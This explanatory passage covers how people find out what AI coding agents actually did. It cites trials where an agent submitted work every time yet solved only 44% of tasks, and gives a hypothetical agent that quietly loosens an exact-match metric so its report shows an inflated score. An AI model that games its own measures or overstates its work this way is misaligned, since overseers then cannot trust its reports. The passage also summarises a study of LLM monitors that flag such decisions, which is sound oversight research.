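For most work by AI agents, someone has to find out what the agent did, and the finished product may reveal little. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports trials in which one model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. Jarmak warns that a reviewer who sees a short list of changes and passed tests may never see the riskiest decisions.

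Suppose an agent has to measure how often a model's answers exactly match the correct ones. Partway through, it starts accepting answers with a similar meaning. The program runs, the existing tests pass, and the final report gives a higher score, which readers will take for the exact-match rate. The change is in the code, but they have no reason to look for it.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose a way to bring such decisions to the user's attention. A conventional program, without a language model, collects evidence from the agent's code or work log, records where each piece came from, and groups the pieces by activity. For a log, it puts the user's request next to what the agent did and what the agent reported. A language model acting as a monitor then reads the grouped evidence and lists the decisions the user should check, with the evidence for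 each. The user can go straight to the relevant lines, much as GopherCite's evaluators could judge an answer from a quotation.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on three kinds of software task. In the first, the researchers deleted requirements from the instructions, and the monitor had to notice what the code did that the instructions no longer specified. In the second, they changed five behaviours in a program without making any existing test fail. The third used 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. The monitor saw only the part of each session before the user gave feedback on the agent's work, and had to pick out the decision that needed checking.

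Each model received nine scores, three per task. Organising the evidence raised 67 of the 72 scores compared with the same model's results on the original material, left one unchanged and lowered four. The scores compare the monitors' findings with prepared answers, so they are not evidence that a person would review the work faster or more accurately. On the real sessions, no monitor scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, even with the organised evidence. A user who checked only the decisions on the monitor's list would still miss some that mattered.
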